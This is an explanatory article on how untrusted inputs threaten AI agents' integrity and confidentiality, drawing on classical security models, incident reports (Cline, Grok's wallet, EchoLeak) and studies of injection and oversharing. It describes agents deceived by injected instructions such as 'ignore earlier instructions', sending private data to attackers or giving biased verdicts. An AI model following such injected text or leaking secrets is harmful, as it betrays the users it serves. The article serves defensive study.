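# Integrity and confidentiality threats from less trusted inputs to AI agents

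## What do integrity and confidentiality mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as reading mail or making a payment, to carry out a task. Much of what it reads comes from sources other than the person it works for, such as the sender of an email, the owner of a web page or another agent. If text from one of these sources changes what the agent does or concludes, that is a failure of integrity. A failure of confidentiality occurs when information the agent holds reaches someone who has no permission to read it. Computer security has had separate rules for the two since the 1970s, because a rule that prevents secrets from leaking does not by itself stop bad data from getting in.

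### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. A program around the model puts the user's request into a longer text, the prompt, along with the operator's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The prompt is converted into tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model produces more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

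The model never runs anything itself. It produces text that the surrounding program can recognise as a tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the application decides whether to execute the call, so the application can check it first. The prompt keeps growing because Codex resends the whole history at every step and whenever the user adds a new request to the same conversation. An email that the agent read at its second step is therefore still part of the input when the model picks its ninth tool call, unless the conversation has grown so long that Codex has replaced the history with a shorter version.

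### Instructions and data in one stream

Each message in the prompt carries a role. In Codex, the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant, and higher roles are meant to carry more weight. Tool results have their own marking. But the program joins all of this into one string, which the model processes as a whole. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, describes the protection from such rankings as probabilistic at best. Attackers have also repeatedly got past explicit delimiters around the data.

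David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The model has learned to respond to some sentences as orders and to others as material, and it can get this wrong.

Older systems had a similar weakness, and engineers mostly repaired it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares LLMs to the old telephone network, which carried voices and control commands on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s, a new standard called Signaling System 7 moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types query code into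 a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command beforehand, so the database engine can only treat the contents of the field as a value.

The telephone switch's designers could completely block commands from the caller's voice channel because the switch never needed to accept them. An agent's designers usually can't do the same. Nobody has yet built a language model with that kind of boundary, and agents often need to follow instructions they come across while working. For example, a coding agent that has to install a library must read the library's installation notes and do roughly what they say. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives tool descriptions and add-on skill files as further cases, and compares them to a web page that loads new code as it runs. Browsers allow this, but they track where each script came from and can confine it.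 An agent's instructions are much harder to trace to their origin.

### Indirect prompt injection

This attack has been called prompt injection since 2022. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that in a direct prompt injection, the malicious instruction is in the input that someone submits to the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the kind that matters most for agents, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads during a task, to make the agent act for the attacker. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only somewhere to write that the agent will later read. David C describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in his own CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction.

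He suggests that engineers think of the model as a "confused deputy", the established term for a component with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he thinks language models are "inherently confusable" and that the risk may never go away entirely. This is an expert's hedged judgement, but it follows quite naturally from the model reading its input as a single stream of tokens.

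The running example comes from Costa and colleagues. A user asks her assistant to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. An attacker wrote one of the emails and included a sentence telling the reader to ignore earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

The assistant's first tool call fetches the emails. Their text, including the attacker's sentence, is added to the prompt below the user's request. The model then chooses the next call. If it works as intended, it writes a summary and requests a message to the manager. If it treats the attacker's sentence as an instruction, it requests a message to the attacker containing one of the user's emails. Both calls use the same tool, which the user gave the assistant permission to use, so a program that checks only whether the assistant may send email would allow either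 one.

### Data coming in and data going out

An agent has integrity when sources without the authority to influence its actions and conclusions do not improperly influence them. Integrity is at risk when data comes in from a less trusted source, so the question to ask is who could have written the data. In the running example, this question arises when the assistant opens the mailbox. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those permitted to read it. It is at risk when data goes out to a reader with fewer permissions, so when the assistant sends something, the question is who will be able to read it.

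Untrusted data is data that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered. The term refers only to where the data came from, so untrusted data may still be true and harmless, as most email from outside is.

The classical treatment of integrity is Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Until then, security in military computing had meant controlling who could see classified information, and Biba wanted equally rigorous control over who could change it. By his definition, part of a computer system has integrity if it can be trusted to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one. He separated direct threats, where an attacker overwrites protected data, from indirect ones, where the attacker supplies data or a procedure that the victim then uses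 as if it were sound. He compared the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poisoning someone's food. Prompt injection is an indirect threat. Biba also recognised that to stop such attacks, the system must be able to determine, at each access, the ultimate source of the information and the path by which it arrived.

He assumed that somebody had already verified that the program behaved properly, so the remaining job was to keep it from being corrupted. That assumption does not carry over to AI agents, because nobody can currently verify that a language model behaves properly. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misinterpret the user's intentions even when all the data it receives is trusted. Integrity in this sense keeps untrusted parties from steering the agent, but it doesn't ensure that the agent acts correctly.

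### The rules of Bell-LaPadula and Biba

The secrecy rules are a few years older. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked them out in the early 1970s for military computers that held material at several levels of classification. Every document has a level and so does every program, and there are two prohibitions:

- No reading up: a program may not read anything above its own level.
- No writing down: a program may not write to anything below its own level.

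Without the second rule, a program with top-secret clearance could legitimately read a top-secret file and then copy it into a public one. With both rules in force, information can't move to a lower level. The MITRE report stresses that this holds even for untrusted programs, which makes the idea attractive for language models. In symbols, if sl gives the level of a program s or a document o, then s may read o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s), and may write to o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o).

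Biba turned both prohibitions round. His levels measure how far the system can rely on something, and the rules of his strict policy are:

- No reading down: a program may not take in data less trustworthy than itself.
- No writing up: a program may not alter data more trustworthy than itself.

A subject s may read an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o), and may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s), where il is the integrity level. For example, a payroll program may not take its figures from a form that anyone can fill in, and a guest account may not edit the payroll tables. Girrens and Wang restate the confidentiality and integrity models for agents: sensitive data should not flow to unauthorised destinations, and low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity data.

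Taken literally, Biba's strict rules would forbid the assistant in the running example from opening the mailbox, because the assistant acts with the user's authority and the mailbox contains text from outsiders. Biba also had a softer alternative, the low-water mark policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers the program's own level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. David C passes on a modern rule of thumb that is nearly the same: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's.

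This rule is sensible but awkward. In the MITRE report, Biba complained of the policy's "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lose the ability to change things it needs to change, and can regain it only by being restarted. The user's assistant would have the same problem, because once it had read her mail, it could no longer send the summary she asked for. Information-flow control attaches labels to individual pieces of data and checks them before an action, and much of the recent work on it is an attempt to avoid this problem.

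### Where the mirror image breaks

The rules for integrity and confidentiality mirror each other, but integrity failures are easier to repair. Suppose an outsider emails that the project will finish two weeks late. The assistant should not rely on this merely because it appears in the email. But the user can check the project plan or call the person responsible, and if the date is right, she can use it like any other fact. If a false date is already in the plan, she can restore the old one.

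Disclosed data can't be recovered in the way altered data can. Earlier guides from the US standards institute NIST could define recovery from an alteration as a return to the version before the change. *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), a later NIST guide, found no process that would "undo" a disclosure, because there is no guaranteed way to get every copy back. The organization can only deal with the financial and reputational damage and do better next time.

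A check on doubtful data can still help after the data has arrived, but a check on a disclosure has to come before it. This difference between integrity and confidentiality applies to data, not to everything an agent does. Paying a fraudster or deleting a file that has no backup may be as final as a leak. Confidentiality also has exceptions, since someone with the authority can decide to release a secret.

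### Trust and secrecy vary independently

Confidentiality and integrity need separate scales, because data can need to be correct without being secret. The MITRE report gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but military logistics in an emergency depend on it being correct, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single scale, on which important data is both secret and trustworthy and everything else is neither, has no level that allows this combination. Biba thought that the two kinds of trust tend to go together in people, because someone who can keep a secret is unlikely to commit sabotage, but he saw no such link for data.

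All four combinations turn up in an agent's ordinary work:

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The user's request | An internal payroll record |
| Untrusted | A web page | A private email from outside |

The first cell is partly a convention. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted and public by default, but their scheme allows a different label when a request contains a secret. An agent may act on the payroll record but has to be careful where it sends the contents. It can quote the web page to anyone but should not follow instructions in it.

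The private email is both untrusted and secret. A typical example is a supplier's confidential quote, which an outsider wrote but the user would not want a competitor to see. In the running example, the attacker's message is also untrusted and secret, while the project updates from the user's colleagues are secret but trusted. Once the assistant has fetched them all, they are in the same prompt, and the next tool call the model requests may use any of them.

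## What harm can untrusted data do when no secret is involved?

An outsider who can steer an agent can do damage without stealing anything. In the running example, the attacker's email could tell the assistant to delete the other project emails, or give a false delivery date that the assistant then passes on to the manager. Neither attack reveals information to anyone who shouldn't have it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, separates the risk of private data leaking from the risk of unauthorised actions and corrupted data. The second risk covers false information given to the user, poisoned entries in an agent's memory, and unwanted changes to files or databases.

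### Instructions, values and judgments

In the May 2026 position paper *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. They argue that an agent should preserve the user's intent when it translates a request into tool calls, just as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of source code. The comparison is imperfect, since a programming language has exact rules of meaning and a request in English does not. They use it to examine where the translation can go wrong, and arrive at three conditions for untrusted data and a fourth, tool integrity, which requires add-on software to do only what it declares.

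Instruction integrity requires that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. It fails, for example, when a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent follows an instruction in the email to forward all her files. This leaks the files, but integrity would fail in the same way if the email's instruction were to delete them.

The condition allows for delegation. If the user tells the agent to follow a recipe from a web page, the steps in the recipe count as authorised, within the scope of what she delegated. This also covers a coding agent that has to read a library's installation notes, though somebody still has to decide what the delegation includes. "Install this library" presumably covers downloading the other packages it needs but not switching off the firewall, even if the notes include that step.

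Data-flow integrity concerns the values that go into a tool call. Even if the user wanted the call and the agent picked the right tool, one of the values may come from the wrong source. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and the agent takes the account number from an email, which anyone could have sent, instead of the company's supplier records. The email needn't contain any instruction. For this reason, Kim and colleagues distinguish malicious data injection, which includes attacker-supplied values for financial parameters, from prompt injection.

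Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls this kind of failure "authority laundering", in which a value that should only be evidence determines what a privileged tool does. His example is the log that a software project produces when it automatically tests new code. A coding agent may use the log to learn which file failed, but the log's contents should not determine which command runs on the live database, mark a change as approved or trigger a second write. The same source can therefore be good enough for one field of a tool call, such as the name of the file to repair, but not for another, such as the approval field.

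He adds that checking where the characters came from isn't enough. A tool's name may come from the operator's trusted list, but if an attacker's text caused the model to pick that tool, the attacker made the choice.

Judgment integrity requires that the agent's reasoning serve the user's objectives and resist adversarial influence from untrusted data. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A submitted paper claims that leading experts widely regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent scores it too generously. The score is wrong even though the claim isn't an order, the agent calls only tools it should, and every value in the call is where it belongs.

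### How this differs from the classical division

Qu and colleagues use data-flow integrity in a broader sense than the payment example suggests. Their definition, which is largely about secrets, requires the system to mark sensitive data when the agent reads it and to block tool calls that would send it to an unauthorised destination. In their main example, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. An instruction hidden in a log file makes the agent also send the teammate the program's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys.

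Under the classical division, this is two failures, one of integrity in the report and one of confidentiality when the teammate received it. Another of their examples is only a confidentiality failure, in which one user's private budget appears in an answer to a different user without any attacker being involved. In a third example, which involves no secret, a file path meant for reading ends up being used for writing, so the agent may overwrite the file.

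Qu and colleagues classify failures by the stage of the agent's work that went wrong, while the classical division classifies them by the property that was lost. The difference matters in practice because a system could block every unauthorised disclosure and still send a payment to the attacker's account. When no secret is involved, the relevant part of data-flow integrity is whether each value comes from a source with the authority to supply it.

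### The invariance condition

Qu and colleagues make judgment integrity precise with an equation. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches. Let δ be something an attacker inserts into d that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. The condition is that, for every such δ,

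J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the data with the insertion.

In the reviewing example, q might be "score this paper from 1 to 10" and d the paper. Suppose the agent gives the honest version a 5, and the researchers then insert the sentence about leading experts. Their experiments and proofs haven't changed, so a correct reviewer would still give a 5. If the agent now gives a 7, it has violated the condition. If the researchers had instead added an experiment that closed a gap in their argument, the correct score would have changed, so the addition would be relevant to the task and the agent could properly raise its score.

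The equation tests only for manipulation, so an agent that gives every paper a 5 satisfies it without being a competent reviewer. It must hold for every possible irrelevant insertion, so testing can find violations but can't show that there are none. Read literally, it would fail most language models even without an attacker, because they usually choose their words with some randomness and may give the same paper a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next. A practical test would have to compare average scores over many runs.

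Lies are a harder problem. Suppose the researchers insert a table of invented results. A careful reviewer who has only the paper might well be right to raise the score. So on the most natural reading, the invented table is relevant to the task and the condition doesn't apply, although the review is now misleading. Catching this would require checking the paper against something outside it, such as the raw data.

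### Why judgment is the hardest to protect

An agent's designers can often decide which tools it will call, and which sensitive values it will pass to them, before it reads any untrusted data. In the payment example, they could have the program take the account number from the supplier records, never from the model, so that an account number in the email would not affect where the money goes.

A review score can't be settled this way, because it is supposed to depend on the paper. The same is true of product rankings based on descriptions and of email summaries. A filter can't simply strip out the persuasive parts either, because a paper's honest claims about its own importance look much like dishonest ones, and some of the honest claims are evidence. A filter that looks for explicit instructions may catch "give a positive review only", but it would probably let a boast through.

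A check on tool calls also can't catch a biased review, because it goes out through the same permitted call as a fair one. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL, a design that works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, with fully enforcing instruction and data-flow integrity, but it does nothing for judgment integrity. They acknowledge the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful and concede that it is harder to formalise than the other two, but argue that leaving it out of the definition would hide a gap that current defences mostly ignore. That seems right, though it means the definition includes a condition that no current method can enforce.

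### Cases where the damage was an action or a verdict

On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, traces this to an AI agent that sorted incoming bug reports on GitHub, the site where Cline keeps its code. Any GitHub user could file a report for the agent to analyse, and the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, could run shell commands. An attacker could therefore put instructions to the agent in a report's title. Willison (2026) gives an example of a title containing a fake tool error and an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package can then run any code its author likes.

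Cline had let the agent read the code and write to bug reports, but not change the code. However, the agent shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published new releases every night and had access to the publishing credentials. An attacker who could run commands could flood the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, plant altered ones, and wait for the nightly job to load them.

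In *Clinejection*, Khan, the security researcher who found the vulnerability, warned that it would let anyone with a GitHub account publish malware to millions of developers. He had reported it privately to Cline on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he went public on 9 February, and then it deleted the wrong npm token. Eight days later, a third party used the token that was still active.

The altered release installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking. The release was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk and reports that nobody accessed user data. But OpenClaw has full access to the machine, and those users hadn't chosen to install it. The attack did expose a secret, a publishing token,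 but the harm that reached users was unwanted software. The same route could have delivered something much worse.

The second case needed no stolen credential. In early May 2026, an attacker on the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to translate a message in Morse code. According to the AI-testing firm Giskard (2026), the message was an order to send 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB to a particular address. Grok translated it accurately, and Bankrbot, a trading bot connected to a wallet associated with Grok, treated the translation as a valid command and made the transfer. Giskard values the tokens at $150,000 to $174,000, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of up to $200,000.

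These accounts are second-hand, because the attacker's post has disappeared and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relies on other people's descriptions of it. CryptoSlate reports that nobody compromised a private key, the secret that controls a wallet. The attacker didn't need one, because the bot was already allowed to spend the money. Most of the funds came back, according to TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*.

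Attackers have also tried to manipulate the verdicts that AI systems give. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, documents injections that its researchers observed on live websites. In the most striking case, from December 2025, one site used 24 injection techniques at once to try to get past AI systems that vet advertisements, according to the summary in AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web*. This is good evidence that somebody put effort into getting a false approval, but weaker evidence about how often such systems give one.

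### How much injected text is on the web?

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, out of 1.2 billion addresses, or about one page in 124,000.

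Two further sources, which scan servers directly, brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted them by purpose, and some have more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict reuse of content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
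| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the injected prompts are meant to steal data. Most of the disruptive prompts are meant to make the AI produce garbage, such as a string of random numbers, though 157 contain commands, such as one that would delete a database table. The promotional prompts are meant to bias the AI's judgment, with 502 calling for positive reviews and 48 recommending a job candidate.

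Site operators themselves had placed about 80% of these texts in the Common Crawl data, often to keep automated scrapers away, so many of them are not attacks in the usual sense. A publisher may have good reasons for this, but an agent still fails its user if a line in a page's code makes it return random numbers instead of the summary the user asked for.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor, for instance because they were in the page's metadata or in text that matched the background. The researchers gave 13 models the same 100 injected pages in four formats and asked for summaries. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, but in only 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which contains clues that the text was hidden. Small models reached 8% on plain text. The lowest rate, 0.2%, was for the raw server response, but it is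 misleadingly low because about a quarter of those runs ended in errors, mostly from input that was too long. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The injections were crude and the task involved no tools, so the figures don't carry over to skilled attacks or to agents that can act.

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl, which used pattern matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. The findings were similar: pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and pages meant to deter AI agents, including one that leads them to a page of text that never stops loading. Google found only a small number of attempts at data theft. Several sites had instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought were unlikely to succeed.

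Google also reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without a published count, the rise is hard to interpret, because the level could still be very low. Both searches looked for known wordings, so they missed disguised or unusual ones, and both relied on an archive that leaves out most social media. Neither would have found the Morse code message to Grok. The counts are best read as a lower bound on the injections people put on public pages, and we can infer little from them about targeted attacks through email, bug reports or chat.

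### Why protecting secrets does not prevent these harms

If everything an agent handles is public, every document and program has the same secrecy level. The Bell-LaPadula rules then forbid nothing, so an attacker's web page can influence any action the agent takes. Adding secrets doesn't solve this problem, because a program with a high clearance can still read public material.

Redaction has a similar limitation. It removes passwords, names or other sensitive details from what an agent reads or sends. A false delivery date, a boast in a scientific paper and an order to delete files aren't sensitive, so a redactor would leave them in. In the payment example, a redactor that removed all account numbers would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the payment the user wanted.

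Access limits include limits on what an agent may read and on what it may do. Kim and colleagues list credential management, such as keeping keys in a separate vault, as a defence against leaks only. They list access control as a defence against both leaks and unauthorised actions, which makes sense, since an agent without a payment tool can't make a payment. But permission to use a payment tool doesn't establish who prompted a particular payment. The same is true of the email tool in the running example and of Bankrbot, which was permitted to transfer the tokens.

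Cline has removed the agents that sorted bug reports, and any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no access to a shell. These changes would have blocked the February attack at its first step. But a bug report's title could still mislead a read-only agent into treating a serious fault as trivial.

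## When does an integrity failure become a leak, and when does a leak need no attack?

An integrity failure becomes a leak when an attacker steers an agent that holds a secret and can send it somewhere the attacker can read it. An agent can also leak a secret without being attacked, for example by putting more into an email than the task required, and stopping attackers doesn't prevent such leaks.

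### How the injected email leads to a leak

In the running example, an outsider's email tells the assistant to send the top email in the user's mailbox to an outside address. The attack goes through four steps:

1. The user asks for a summary of the project emails, to be sent to her manager. Both properties hold.
2. The assistant fetches the emails, including the attacker's. Both properties still hold, because a malicious instruction does no harm until the model acts on it.
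3. The model requests a message to the attacker's address containing the top email. Integrity fails here, because the attacker has chosen what the assistant does next.
4. The program sends the message. Confidentiality fails here.

The program can still refuse to send the message between the third and fourth steps. The attacker would have steered the model, and the user might not get her summary, but her mail would stay private. Costa and colleagues point out that checking who may read an outgoing message doesn't prevent injection, but limits what an injection can achieve.

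Whether an integrity failure also becomes a leak sometimes depends on luck. Suppose an attacker's email gets an assistant to send him the newest email in the inbox. If the newest email is his own, he learns nothing secret except that the assistant follows strangers' instructions, but the integrity failure is just as bad as if the assistant had sent him someone else's email.

Kim and colleagues describe how an agent can be led to put private data in a web address rather than an email. If the application loads the address automatically, the request carries the data to the attacker's server. Their worked example of the whole chain is EchoLeak, in which a malicious document inside a company email caused an assistant to send sensitive data to an outside server without the victim clicking on anything.

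### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces this chain to three conditions. The agent can access private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate outward. The attacker needs all three: data to steal, content through which to instruct the agent, and a channel for sending the data out.

The three parts of the trifecta often come together in a single tool. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The server let an agent read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed code changes. An email tool supplies most of the trifecta, because a mailbox contains secrets and accepts messages from anybody.

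Willison lists 17 cases of this kind of data theft between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let the data out. This protects confidentiality, but the integrity failure remains because an attacker can still steer the agent. Users who connect tools from different sources have no vendor to close the channel for them, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

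The trifecta describes when theft by injection is possible. How often such theft succeeds depends on how likely the model is to follow the injected instruction. The trifecta's conditions apply only to theft by injection. An agent can overshare by mistake whenever it has a secret and somebody to send it to.

### Whispers in the Machine

*Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the chain. In its opening demonstration, an agent had access to Google Mail and Google Drive, and instructions to keep passwords secret. A user asked it to summarise an email. The email contained instructions in Japanese to find a particular file in the Drive and email it to the attacker. The file held a four-digit password. The researchers ran the attack 100 times on each of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. It failed once on each, both times because the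 model used a tool incorrectly.

For the main experiment, they needed a definition of a leak that a program could check. They planted a secret string s, such as "The secret key is 1337", in data that one of the agent's tools could reach. If a₁, a₂, … are the agent's successive outputs, a leak occurs when

s ⊆ aᵢ for some aᵢ that the attacker can see,

meaning that the exact string appears somewhere in that output. They built ten agents with email, notes, calendar and cloud storage, and tested 20 arrangements of where the secret and the attacker's text were. The 14 attacks were adapted from earlier work on making models break their rules, including coded text, role play and translation.

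All ten agents leaked the secret. The attacks raised the leak rate by a factor of 1.3 to 8 over a plain demand for it, depending on the model. The smallest models often looked safer, mainly because they struggled to use the tools. Defences such as marking untrusted text or filtering it with a classifier reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but the rate for the larger Llama 3.1 was still about 24%.

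In tests by Evertz and colleagues, with no tools and the secret in its standing instructions, the smaller Llama 3.1 model leaked the secret in 14.6% of attacks and the larger one in 22.4%. With the secret behind a single tool, the rates were 20.3% and 63.0%. The comparison changed where the secret was as well as adding a tool, so the tool may not account for the whole increase. Every trial with the single tool was an attack, so the experiment doesn't show that tools can amplify leakage "even in the absence of an attacker", as the paper concludes. Without tools, neither model leaked the secret when asked harmless questions.

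These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment's lasting contribution is its design, which made confidentiality measurable when most tests of agents checked only whether an attacker could divert them from their task.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta. It names three properties:

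- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session. A session means a single context window, so starting a new one clears everything the model has read. If a task needs all three properties at once, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

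The assistant in the running example has all three properties. Meta discusses a very similar email agent and gives three ways to remove or restrict one of them. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without real data, which removes B but makes the agent little use for summarising the user's mail. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has approved the draft, which restricts C. The last option suits the example best because the user has already named the only person who needs to receive anything.

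The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's rule also covers deletions, payments and other harmful actions, because it adds changes of state to C. Willison welcomed this in *Prompt injection* (2025), but he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without having any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

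Ayzenberg reads the rule as covering most harmful changes of state. Deleting the user's project emails requires access to her mailbox, which is a sensitive system. The trading bot Bankrbot also had all three properties, because it took commands from public posts and controlled a wallet.

It can be hard to recognise what is sensitive. Cline's designers could easily have concluded that their bug-sorting agent lacked B, because it reached the publishing credentials indirectly, through a shared cache.

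A similar problem can arise when an agent's configuration changes partway through a session, which Meta allows. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web and then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This prevents data theft, but the attacker's text may still be in the prompt and can cause damage if the agent can write to those systems. To satisfy the rule, the designer has to switch off writing as well as communication.

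The rule doesn't cover false conclusions, and Meta lists misinformation in the agent's response among the lesser harms left unaddressed. An assistant that can write only to the manager would still pass on an attacker's false delivery date. Meta also warns that a user may approve a request without reading it, in which case the human check adds little.

### Sharing too much by mistake

Suppose a colleague says in one of the genuine project emails that she will be two weeks late because she is having medical treatment, and asks the user to keep the reason private. The manager needs the new date. If the assistant also puts the reason in the summary, it has leaked a secret, even though nobody attacked it and it sent the message to the right person.

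Limiting what the assistant can read wouldn't help, because it needs the email to learn the date. *MNC* (2026), a paper on what agents should pass on to each other, notes that an agent may have permission to read a private record and still send more of it than the next step requires. Deleting words such as "medical" isn't always enough, because the remaining pattern can give away the reason. The manager might guess it from a note that the colleague will be away every Tuesday morning until June. The paper proposes that agents send the minimum the recipient needs. If no acceptable message exists, the system can have the private calculation done elsewhere, send nothing, or ask the user.

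Agents tested on ordinary tasks overshare often enough to matter. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), which surveys this work, reports that prompts telling a model to respect privacy reduce inappropriate disclosures but don't eliminate them, even for leading models. A web agent can also reveal a fact by what it clicks on, without stating it.

### Answering a probing request

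The main experiment by Shim and colleagues, from September 2026, concerns people who ask an agent for information they shouldn't have. In their example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants it. An existing defence prompt tells the agent that whenever someone requests information, it must check who sent the request, ask Mark for consent, and wait for a reply from his own account. The prompt worked well against false urgency and impersonation, with 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items leaking.

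The steps begin only if the model recognises that it has received a request for information. Shim and colleagues designed three attacks to prevent this:

- **Collaborative Workspace Lure:** Emily shares a page that has a blank section for Jane's professional notes, and the agent fills it in with details of Mark's health.
- **Semantic Obfuscation Attack:** Emily shares a mixture of true and false entries about Mark and asks the agent to delete the ones that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves are the true ones.
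- **Channel Decoupling Attack:** Emily's email asks for a one-word reply, "completed", while a separate shared page asks for the full details.

They ran each attack three times on 105 scenarios, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agent and another model to judge the results. They compared several defence prompts with FlowSeal, their own system. The table gives the results for FlowSeal and two of the prompts, a simpler one that asks for consent and the one with strict steps:

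| | Consent prompt | Strict-steps prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items leaked, workspace lure | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Items leaked, obfuscation | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Items leaked, split channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 72.4% |
| Authorised disclosures made | 63.2% | 66.6% | 32.7% |

The paper's main comparisons use the strict-steps prompt, which did worse than the simpler one against all three new attacks. For the split-channel attack, the text gives a starting figure of 38.5%, which doesn't match the results table. FlowSeal is a large improvement over either prompt.

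FlowSeal registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Code outside the model then tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks those to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it passes the protected records and the proposed output to a separate model, which receives none of the conversation and returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". Because this checker has the records, it can recognise paraphrases of them and deletions that reveal protected information.

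The code guarantees that the check happens, but a language model decides the result. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that blocked everything, 1.3% of items leaked under the workspace lure, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they let everything through, 24.9% leaked. Their proof of confidentiality also assumes that the checker never wrongly answers "SAFE".

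FlowSeal's drawback is clearest in the last row of the table. The harmless tasks didn't require any sensitive information, so they didn't test whether FlowSeal allows legitimate sharing. In a separate test where the owner was willing to consent and sharing was the right outcome, FlowSeal's agent shared the information only about a third of the time, mostly because it asked for consent less often.

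In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the obfuscation attack leaked 34.7% of items under PrivacyChecker, a defence that uses a model to judge each flow of information, and none under FlowSeal.

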